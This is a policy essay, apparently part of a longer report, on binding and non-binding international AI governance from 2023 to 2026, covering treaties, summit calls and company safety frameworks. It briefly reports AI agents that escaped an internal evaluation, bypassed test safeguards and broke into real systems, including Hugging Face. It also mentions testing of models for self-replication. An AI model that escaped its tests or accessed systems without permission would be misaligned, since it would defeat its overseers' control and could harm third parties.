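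China could probably have accepted a framework convention in 2023 with regular meetings, help for developing countries and reports of serious incidents, because it has since agreed to something like each of these separately. A cap on AI training, checked by foreign inspectors, would have been harder to accept, because it would have frozen Chinese companies behind American ones while Washington went on restricting their chips. Biden would have had to relax those export controls or persuade Xi to accept a treaty that locked in an American lead. Nothing either government said in public in 2023 suggests that it was ready for that bargain.

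## Binding negotiations on AI that did take place

No president or minister tried to negotiate that bargain, but governments did discuss binding rules for other areas of AI in the same years. In Strasbourg, members of the Council of Europe and their partners wrote a convention on AI and human rights, which has not yet taken effect. In Geneva, the parties to an arms treaty have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that choose their own targets, but they have not agreed to write binding rules.

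### How the Council of Europe wrote its convention

The Council of Europe began work on its AI treaty before ChatGPT was released. In December 2021, one of its expert committees set out possible elements of a legal framework on AI. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, then told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write a framework convention, and drafting started in June 2022. The drafters had a text by the following summer, available as Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023). On 18 December 2023, about six weeks after Bletchley, the Council of Europe (2023) published the draft from the second reading. The ministers adopted the final version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and governments began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September. These dates do not suggest that the summits slowed the drafting.

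The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven other countries. Seven of these were in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 people from civil society and industry attended as observers, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The ministers had admitted only outside states that shared the organisation's values and aims. China, India and Brazil took no part, and Russia had lost its membership in March 2022 after invading Ukraine. China could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

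The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention contains the clearest public link between a summit declaration and a binding treaty. The drafters listed the Bletchley Declaration among the political statements that had inspired them, alongside texts from the G7 and the Council of Europe's Reykjavík summit, but did not say which parts they used. The convention has no provision on frontier models or loss of control, so the declaration's influence was probably small, but it contributed to a binding treaty rather than displacing one.

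### Companies, security and unreleased models

The main dispute was whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States led the countries that wanted it to cover governments' own use of AI and leave companies to each state's discretion, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well.

The compromise is in Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must apply all the rules to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For every other company, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each government declares whether it will do this by applying the full rules to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, a party need not pass new laws and may rely on voluntary measures. On that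 reading, the pledges that Biden collected from AI companies in July 2023 might have counted towards compliance.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the draft convention but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, written for a Berlin think tank, expected the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, since a party that did nothing about companies would break the treaty, though a party could do very little and still comply.

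In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the convention's different treatment of public and private actors to the forum where states negotiated it. The convention is therefore an uncertain guide to what the same governments would have accepted in a forum set up to deal with AI companies.

Few governments have said how they will apply the treaty to companies. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the full rules. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The rest, including Britain and the United States, do not have to decide until they ratify.

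The exclusions matter even more for frontier AI. The convention excludes national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute places defence outside its remit. Parties need not apply the rules to work that protects their national security, though that work must still respect international law. Ordinary policing remains covered. Research is also exempt until a developer makes a system available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

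The research exemption covers most of the months before release, when a laboratory trains a model and tests what it can do. A government worried about loss of control would care a great deal about this period. The exception for risky tests might cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, if agents that escaped from a test also exposed people's private data, but lawyers could dispute that.

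One duty does extend to unreleased systems. Parties must, "as appropriate", tell each other about risks that arise in research and in the private sector. This duty resembles the light agreement on reporting and consultation that Biden could probably have joined without the Senate. However, it concerns threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the risk of a model helping someone build a biological weapon would fit awkwardly into those categories.

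### What parties must do, and who checks

Within these limits, the duties are broad but loosely worded. Each party must take measures to stop AI from undermining elections, courts and the separation of powers, and to protect equality and privacy. Someone must be accountable when a system does harm. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must be able to complain to an authority. Governments must also seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

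The article closest to the summits' concerns deals with risk management. Parties must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, including, "where appropriate", tests before first use and after significant changes. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they consider incompatible with human rights. Each government decides for itself what is appropriate and which uses are incompatible. Even so, a duty to maintain a system of risk management goes beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

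Compliance with the convention depends mostly on what governments report about themselves. Each party must send a report within two years of joining, and at intervals after that, to a Conference of the Parties made up of all the members. The conference, which has no fixed timetable, can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the convention, but its recommendations are not binding. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention sets up no court, penalties or foreign inspections. Each party must appoint one or more independent domestic bodies with enough powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance. A party can leave on three to four months' notice.

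The drafters noted in the convention's preamble that parties may add further instruments on specific issues, so a protocol on frontier models is legally possible. A separate protocol would be easier than amending the convention, because every party must accept an amendment.

### One ratification out of five

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later Albania became the 21st signatory (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed 21 signatures and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The treaty was therefore not in force, and even four more ratifications that day would not have brought it into force before February 2027.

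Some websites have misreported the status of the Council of Europe's AI convention. According to an August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratification by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it, and France has not signed it.

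Wahl (2025) makes a smaller error in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, writing that five "states" must ratify. The treaty requires five "signatories", so the EU's ratification counts. Four more are needed, and at least three of them must come from Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those three will probably come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

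Seven of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration have signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI: Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the closing day of the Paris summit. Britain had signed five months earlier, but that day it refused to sign the summit's non-binding statement.

### Expressive hard law

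Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer in Washington, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is a treaty, and so has the form of hard law, but has so far worked mainly as a signal of support. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported his argument in September 2026. According to Jimoh, a government that signs can improve its reputation by saying it backs the first binding treaty on AI, and the text is broad and flexible enough that it does not have to change its laws at once. He does not consider the signatures empty, because signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose even before they ratify it.

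Much of the convention fits this description. The drafters wrote in the explanatory report that they did not intend to create new human rights or human rights obligations. Many of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can satisfy them with laws it already has. The measures can also be guidance with no legal force. The July 2023 draft required parties to act "in their domestic legal system", whereas the final text also accepts "other measures". The EU, the only party to ratify, told the Council of Europe that it would carry out the rules on companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed.

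Other articles would impose obligations that a purely symbolic text would not need. A country without an independent body able to oversee the state's use of AI would have to create one or give an existing regulator new powers. Governments would also have to offer people an effective way to complain and explain their record to other governments. They could not accept only parts of the convention, because the only reservation it allows is for federal states, whose central governments may not control everything their provinces do.

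Slow ratification is the best evidence for Jimoh's view, but Portfolio relays two possible explanations for it. Governments may need time for parliamentary votes, legal checks and new rules. They may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually create shared expectations about how to regulate AI while rivals remain free of them. If the second explanation is right, some governments think the convention would constrain them once it was in force, and the text is harder than the label implies. Even Norway, which accepted the strictest option on companies on the first day, still has not ratified.

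Two years is also too short a wait to prove much. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which likewise required five ratifications, including three from member states, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004, more than two and a half years later. Jimoh's phrase fairly describes the AI convention as it stands in 2026. It would fairly describe the treaty itself if, a few years from now, most signatories still had not ratified it, or had ratified it and reported only laws they already had.

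### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts or bans weapons thought to be especially cruel, such as blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons came onto the UN's agenda in 2013, when an expert reporting to the Human Rights Council warned that they might target civilians without human involvement. The CCW's parties began discussing them in Geneva the next year, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said in an interview with the podcast host Goldberg. The talks had been going on for nine years when delegates met at Bletchley.

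Talks on autonomous weapons continued alongside the summits. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, 164 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Two weeks later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and the CCW's review conference in November 2026 was the obvious place to launch negotiations.

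The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, blames this rule for the CCW's failure to adopt any new weapons law in 30 years. That slightly overstates the failure, because the parties adopted a binding protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. But the protocol did not ban any weapon, and states that wanted to ban cluster munitions did so outside the CCW in 2008.

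The draft text had been weakened before the conference opened. At a session in Geneva in September, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on edits and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama still wanted the conference to start treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules.

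The table sets out the positions that news reports attributed to the main military powers at the conference.

| Country | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing humanitarian law is enough; no new restrictions |
| United States | Reluctant to accept a binding treaty, but looking for wording everyone could accept |
| Israel | Against the proposal for binding rules |
| China | In favour of a new protocol, or open to one |
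| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye | A political document without the force of a treaty |

The European positions are hard to determine. Antena 3 also lists European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. Some may have been open to a protocol eventually but unwilling to promise one at this conference.

China's position is less demanding than it looks. In a 2022 working paper, it limited "unacceptable" weapons to lethal systems that combine several features, including that nobody can switch them off after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban on these terms without giving up much. Similarly, it has supported a UN institution on AI but never asked anyone to negotiate one.

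Russia did most to obstruct the conference. It blocked the agenda on the first day and demanded limits on participation by the EU and non-governmental organisations, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН об автономном оружии* (2026), which is also based on The Guardian's reporting. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had stalled on purpose, while the Americans had looked for a compromise. But the United States also slowed the talks. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American suggestion that states take five years to agree on a mandate, RBC-Ukraine reported. She pointed out that governments can negotiate an entire treaty in 15 months.

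The conference ended on 21 November. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. A group of government experts has two years to write it and will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. No state committed itself to binding rules, and because the group must also work by consensus, Russia can object again at every stage.

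Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded states that a month earlier, in a General Assembly committee, 163 of them had called for negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts previously had only to draft elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself, but this is a small step for three years of work.

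The consensus rule also makes the record hard to interpret. A government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet, or even look helpful, if another is certain to object. Readers cannot tell from the conference report whether, without Russia in the room, the United States and Israel would have given way or one of them would have blocked the mandate itself.

### How far two cases reach

The strong version of the displacement claim, that the summits stopped binding talks on AI altogether, is wrong. The Council of Europe finished its convention between the first and second summits, and the United Kingdom, which hosted the first, later signed it. The deadlock in Geneva began long before the summits and has other causes.

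These talks do not rule out the narrower claim that the summits used up the political attention needed for a treaty on frontier AI. Both sets of talks began before anyone planned a summit and had mandates, committees and staff, so continuing them took less attention than starting new ones would have. The agreement on China's World AI Cooperation Organization is better evidence on this point because China proposed the organization, and other governments signed the agreement, after the summits had begun. However, the agreement does not appear to limit frontier models either.

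Neither negotiation dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Strasbourg drafters exempted most research on unreleased systems, and the Geneva delegates were discussing weapons. A critic could even add the convention to the list of substitutes, since the Council of Europe calls it the first binding international treaty on AI and a minister who has signed it can cite it to anyone who asks for an AI treaty.

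The two cases are more informative about feasibility. In Strasbourg, a fairly friendly group reached agreement by loosening the rules on private companies and leaving out defence, national security and most research. A treaty on frontier AI would need firm rules on these matters, since a handful of companies build the models, armed forces want them, and the danger may appear before release. Governments that rejected uniform rules for companies that screen job applicants would probably have fought harder over rules for OpenAI and Google.

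In Geneva, the parties included the United States, China and Russia, and one of them was able to prevent negotiations. The Geneva and Strasbourg talks differed in subject as well as membership, so two cases are not enough to tell whether small groups are better able to write treaties than large ones. Russia might have blocked a human rights convention too if it had still been a member, and the Strasbourg group might have failed to agree on weapons.

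Frontier AI may also be easier to negotiate over than autonomous weapons in one respect. A model that escapes control could harm the country that built it, so rivals share an interest in preventing that. They lack this shared interest on autonomous weapons, because an army that gives one up loses an advantage over its enemies. This difference is the main reason to think that the Geneva deadlock would not recur.

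A frontier treaty would also have faced suspicion from developing countries, a difficulty that neither case tested. Dwan, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of September 2024, told Goldberg that these countries had suspected talk of AI safety of being a way to deny them the technology, much as some of them see the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She thinks agreement on safety is growing but very recent. If she is right, a global treaty proposed in 2023 would have had to win over many governments besides those of the US and China, and some of them were not yet ready to discuss safety at all.

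## Whether other states could act without the two powers

By the autumn of 2026, developing countries were much more willing to discuss the dangers of AI. At the UN General Assembly that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Neither the United States nor China offered to lead, so other governments issued their own calls. Finland and Norway published one in September, France published another on 9 November, and the UN and Barbados issued a third two weeks later.

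International law allows other states to make a treaty with one another without the votes of 67 American senators or Xi Jinping's consent. But the treaty might have little effect on AI laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou, and the governments that could join it may not want to be bound at all.

### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York on 21 September 2026. Støre said worries voiced by people in the AI companies had prompted it, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders also pointed to AI systems that had recently bypassed test safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

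The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is about a page long and makes three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

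Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, the model that no government had taken up in the Security Council three years earlier. The leaders of twenty countries had now asked for something similar in their own names, the largest shift towards binding rules in the public record on frontier AI. Guterres welcomed the call on the day it was launched (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

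The leaders promised very little themselves, however. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing, which only a law can impose, but did not ask any government to pass one and set no deadline. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly noted that the call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate later. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that the new institution would set binding standards, but the leaders wrote only "standards".

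Twenty-one leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, two of them from Finland, signed at the launch, as did the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. By 20 November the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues. Kazakhstan's president signed although his country had already joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, so a signature is weak evidence of where a government stands.

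Norway's own record gives some indication of how far the sponsors would go. Norway could have bound itself to an existing AI treaty, without asking any other government, by ratifying the Council of Europe's convention. It has not yet done so, though the delay may be ordinary parliamentary business.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to discuss frontier models. Six countries signed the resulting Paris Call for AI safety and security: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, Stanciuc reported. By 20 November, 17 states had signed, and at the Bridgetown summit Macron gave the total as 18 heads of state and government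 and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The companies promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) also reports that governments, developers and researchers jointly promised to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses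 borders.

The Paris Call returned to safety 21 months after a summit in the same city whose final statement mentioned risk once. Its signatories named the Seoul company commitments and the Call for Control among the work they were building on, and the Élysée text records agreement on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". This is evidence against the view that the series drifted irreversibly away from safety, although the Paris Call came out of a separate meeting with far fewer governments.

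CeSIA, a French AI safety group, fairly objected that the call is too weak. Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits, whereas the Seoul commitments had at least required each company to set its own. A shutdown mechanism is less useful without agreement on when to use it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties. The public repository is a better idea than the critics allow, since it would let outsiders compare models tested in the same way, but its value depends on what companies are willing to call "not sensitive".

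Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not among the first six signatories. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and wanted to make AI a leading issue at the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The United States and China are both members of the G20, so Britain was still aiming for an agreement that included them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

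### Bridgetown and the UN bodies

The UN and Barbados held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the end, Guterres asked governments to agree on an AI Risk Management Framework and, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), to develop it within a year. He wanted independent evaluation of powerful models, comparable tests, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. WAM (2026) reported that he favoured compatible national approaches over one model for every country.

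Three days earlier, Gill, the UN envoy, had said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and presented it as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Because of its name, Guterres's framework could be mistaken for a framework convention, but it would be soft law even if every government adopted it, unless states later decided otherwise.

| Text | Issued by | Endorsers | Main request |
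|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Finland and Norway | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 32 and the Commission by 20 November | Explore an international institution for standards and verification |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | France | 6 countries and 10 companies at launch; 17 and 10 by 20 November | Common evaluation, incident reporting, clearer liability |
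| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November 2026 | UN and Barbados | No published list | A risk management framework within a year, and money for poorer countries |

The last request took up much of the Bridgetown meeting. Gill quoted World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Participants proposed that countries in a region share a pool of AI chips. Guterres wants a fund for AI in developing countries to start with about $3 billion, but the hosts' declaration names no donors, Berliner Zeitung reported. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda. The organisers seem to have learned from the suspicion that Dwan described, since they offered help with access and safety together.

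All three calls rely on two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity, not for their governments. They review existing research and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments what the evidence shows about a danger but not how to respond. In September 2026 it also released a brief on the risk of losing control of AI. The panel has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a model for testing, and its remit excludes military AI.

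The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum where governments, companies and researchers discuss the panel's findings. It held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before. Governments will draw on the chairs' summaries of the discussion when they review the UN's digital policies in 2027. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules or give anyone a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It could show that many governments want a treaty, but starting negotiations would take a decision by the General Assembly.

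The five Nordic countries had supported this design from early on, and welcomed the start of talks on the two bodies in their *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations* (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN, 2025). Nineteen months later, Finland and Norway were asking for an institution with powers that neither body has.

### Four levers

States other than the two powers still have some influence over the companies that build frontier models, because they buy from these companies, supply them, test their models and have courts where victims can sue.

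Other states' first source of leverage is access to their markets. Macron argued at Bridgetown that access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a similar condition for government purchases, requiring suppliers to provide an off-switch for whatever they sold. The EU's AI Act already imposes binding duties on any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties apply to models that may pose systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

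The EU's 27 member states, none of which leads in frontier AI, already have binding rules on it that apply to American and Chinese companies. Other signatories could agree by treaty to impose the same conditions, so that a company that stayed away would lose more sales. Companies can still withhold products, as Meta did with some of its models in Europe in 2024. Washington can also retaliate, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American firms. Conditions of sale are weakest for models that a company uses only in-house. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a company's internal evaluation, so a ban on selling them would not have prevented the break-in.

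Other states could in theory also use the chip supply chain to control those models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German firm Zeiss makes their mirrors. The Dutch and German governments both signed the Call for Control. If they blocked supplies to anyone whose chips went to untested models, AI companies would be affected within a few years, though the chips already in data centres would keep working.

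The Netherlands would find that power very hard to use. It has never let ASML sell these machines to China, so any new pressure would fall mostly on American companies and on Taiwan, which makes their chips and depends on American arms. ASML also builds the machines' light sources in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over the company. A Dutch minister would be asking parliament to start a trade war with the country's main military ally over a danger that the US government calls manageable. Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts, and neither was on the Call for Control's first list.

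Shared testing is much easier, and governments have begun it. Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent on 12 November for Norway's national AI hub to work with the British institute on evaluating models. It is non-binding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), and the two governments plan a more detailed memorandum. Countries without large laboratories can also help by testing models in their own languages, which the developers do badly. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, said in Bridgetown that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a safeguard that works in English may need separate tests in other languages.

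Shared testing is limited because the companies decide what to hand over. Britain's institute has no legal right to see a model before release. A treaty could fix this for models sold in member countries by requiring a test and obliging every member to accept the result. Members would enforce the requirement through access to their markets.

The last option is liability, the duty to pay for harm. Mottley said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, but it is unclear whether the bank could currently collect. A Barbadian court could rule in its favour, but if the laboratory had no assets in the country, the bank would need an American court to enforce the judgment. A treaty among forty states could let the bank enforce it in any of them where the laboratory has assets.

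Even Europe has hesitated over liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. A revised EU law on defective products will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help Mottley's bank. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. It might make a company more careful about ordinary breaches, but it is a poor remedy for a catastrophe whose damages would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.

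Matthias Spielkamp, the head of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, thinks governments should use these laws before they negotiate anything. He told the news agency AWP that politicians were losing control over the companies rather than over the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the United States could enforce existing European rules and anti-hacking laws now, and that prison terms or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. He is probably right that the EU should enforce its laws before negotiating. His plan is less useful to Barbados or Kenya, which cannot deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars on their own, and half of it depends on an American government that prefers voluntary pledges.

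### Treaties among middle powers

Some writers have proposed that middle powers, countries with influence but without a leading AI industry, should start a treaty without waiting for the United States and China. Perhaps the boldest plan appeared in a late 2025 paper by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens on how such countries could prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would agree not to build it and would put economic pressure on any country that tried, including the superpowers. The pressure would increase as more countries joined, until both powers had reason to accept a general ban.

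The plan avoids one objection to the campaigners' treaty of 2023, which needed both powers at the start. But a member that restricted trade with the United States would suffer at once, while every state, including those that stayed out, would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. Any member could leave in return for a better trade deal. A government would accept those terms only if it thought superintelligence both likely and very dangerous, and the leaders who signed the Call for Control did not say that.

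Many of these governments also want to catch up. In March 2026 Canadian and Norwegian ministers agreed to look into joint work on frontier models with safety as a founding principle. Their statement, published by the Norwegian government (2026), also promised to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity". A treaty that limited only its members' laboratories would leave OpenAI and DeepSeek free and handicap companies such as Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral, which these governments hope will reduce their dependence on American and Chinese firms.

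Open models also limit what a coalition could do, because anyone can download their weights and run them. A coalition could fine a developer for publishing a dangerous model, or order a site such as Hugging Face to remove it, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. If a Chinese or American laboratory published a model that no member had tested, people in every member state could download it the same day.

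A more limited treaty among these states could require members to report serious incidents to one another, accept each other's test results, set the same conditions for selling a model, and enforce each other's judgments against developers. None of this needs American or Chinese consent, and EU law already contains much of it. The treaty would give companies a reason to test before selling, and Washington or Beijing could join it later, but it would not stop a dangerous training run in a country outside it.

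### More alarm, the same form

In 2023 governments were worried about what AI might do. By 2026 they had seen agents break into real systems, and the chief executives of the leading companies were asking for a slower pace. Governments still chose declarations, even though no American or Chinese negotiator had a veto over the Finnish, French or Barbadian texts.

In 2026, a group of more frightened governments acting outside the summit series chose soft law, which counts against the claim that the summits displaced a treaty. If officials avoided a binding text in 2023 because Bletchley was coming, one might expect these governments to have sought one. Their choice suggests that most of them prefer soft law with or without a summit. It also weakens the case for blaming only the two powers, since the EU, Canada and Norway could have bound themselves to more than they did.

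A critic of the summits could reasonably reply that three years of declarations may have taught foreign ministries to respond to AI with more declarations, and the Paris Call builds openly on the Seoul commitments. The organisers also had only two months between the attack on Hugging Face and the Call for Control, which is too little time to write a treaty. The Council of Europe needed almost two years from the start of drafting. Heads of government who want a treaty often begin by saying so in a statement.

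The signatories' next step will be better evidence of their intentions than the texts are. Guterres's one-year deadline could go unmet, as the Seoul plan on thresholds did, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet it. The 32 states behind the Call for Control could ask the General Assembly now for a mandate to negotiate the institution they described, and American opposition alone would not stop them. The Assembly voted 79 to 60 to open the cybercrime negotiations in 2019, with the United States against. There is no public sign that any of the 32 has drafted such a request.

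## Whether the voluntary commitments were kept

Soft law may be enough if people act on it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the best test of this among the summit texts, because each company promised to publish a document by a fixed date and outsiders can check whether it did. Evidence that the companies changed their behaviour would weaken the claim that the summits produced only words.

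The companies made eight numbered promises. Besides setting thresholds, publishing a framework and stopping if nothing could bring the risk down, they promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, write down what they would do if a model reached a threshold, assign staff and money to these commitments, and tell the public how they were carrying them out, unless that increased the risk or exposed sensitive commercial information. Finally, they promised to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none did.

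Magic and Nvidia from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China later joined the original sixteen companies, which brought the total to twenty by February 2025.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks of this kind before the Seoul summit, and the Seoul text drew on them, as Ritchie and colleagues note. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had helped Anthropic write the first one. In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted only those three as detailed public policies. By the March 2025 edition, a month after the Paris summit deadline, nine more companies had published a policy.

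The number was still twelve in December 2025, and eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. Some accounts give six, because METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats two companies separately: IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI on its own devices. The other six, which had published no framework by the deadline, were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Mistral, the leading AI developer in France, the host country.

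The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers only seven of the twenty signatories. Five had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not, two years after the Seoul summit.

The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were willing to comply, but the others faced no visible consequences for missing it. Governments at the Paris summit did not name any of them.

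Chinese companies have made similar promises at home. Seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025, as Zhang and colleagues report. They promised to test models before release and throughout their use. But a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or help with cyberattacks, without publishing the results.

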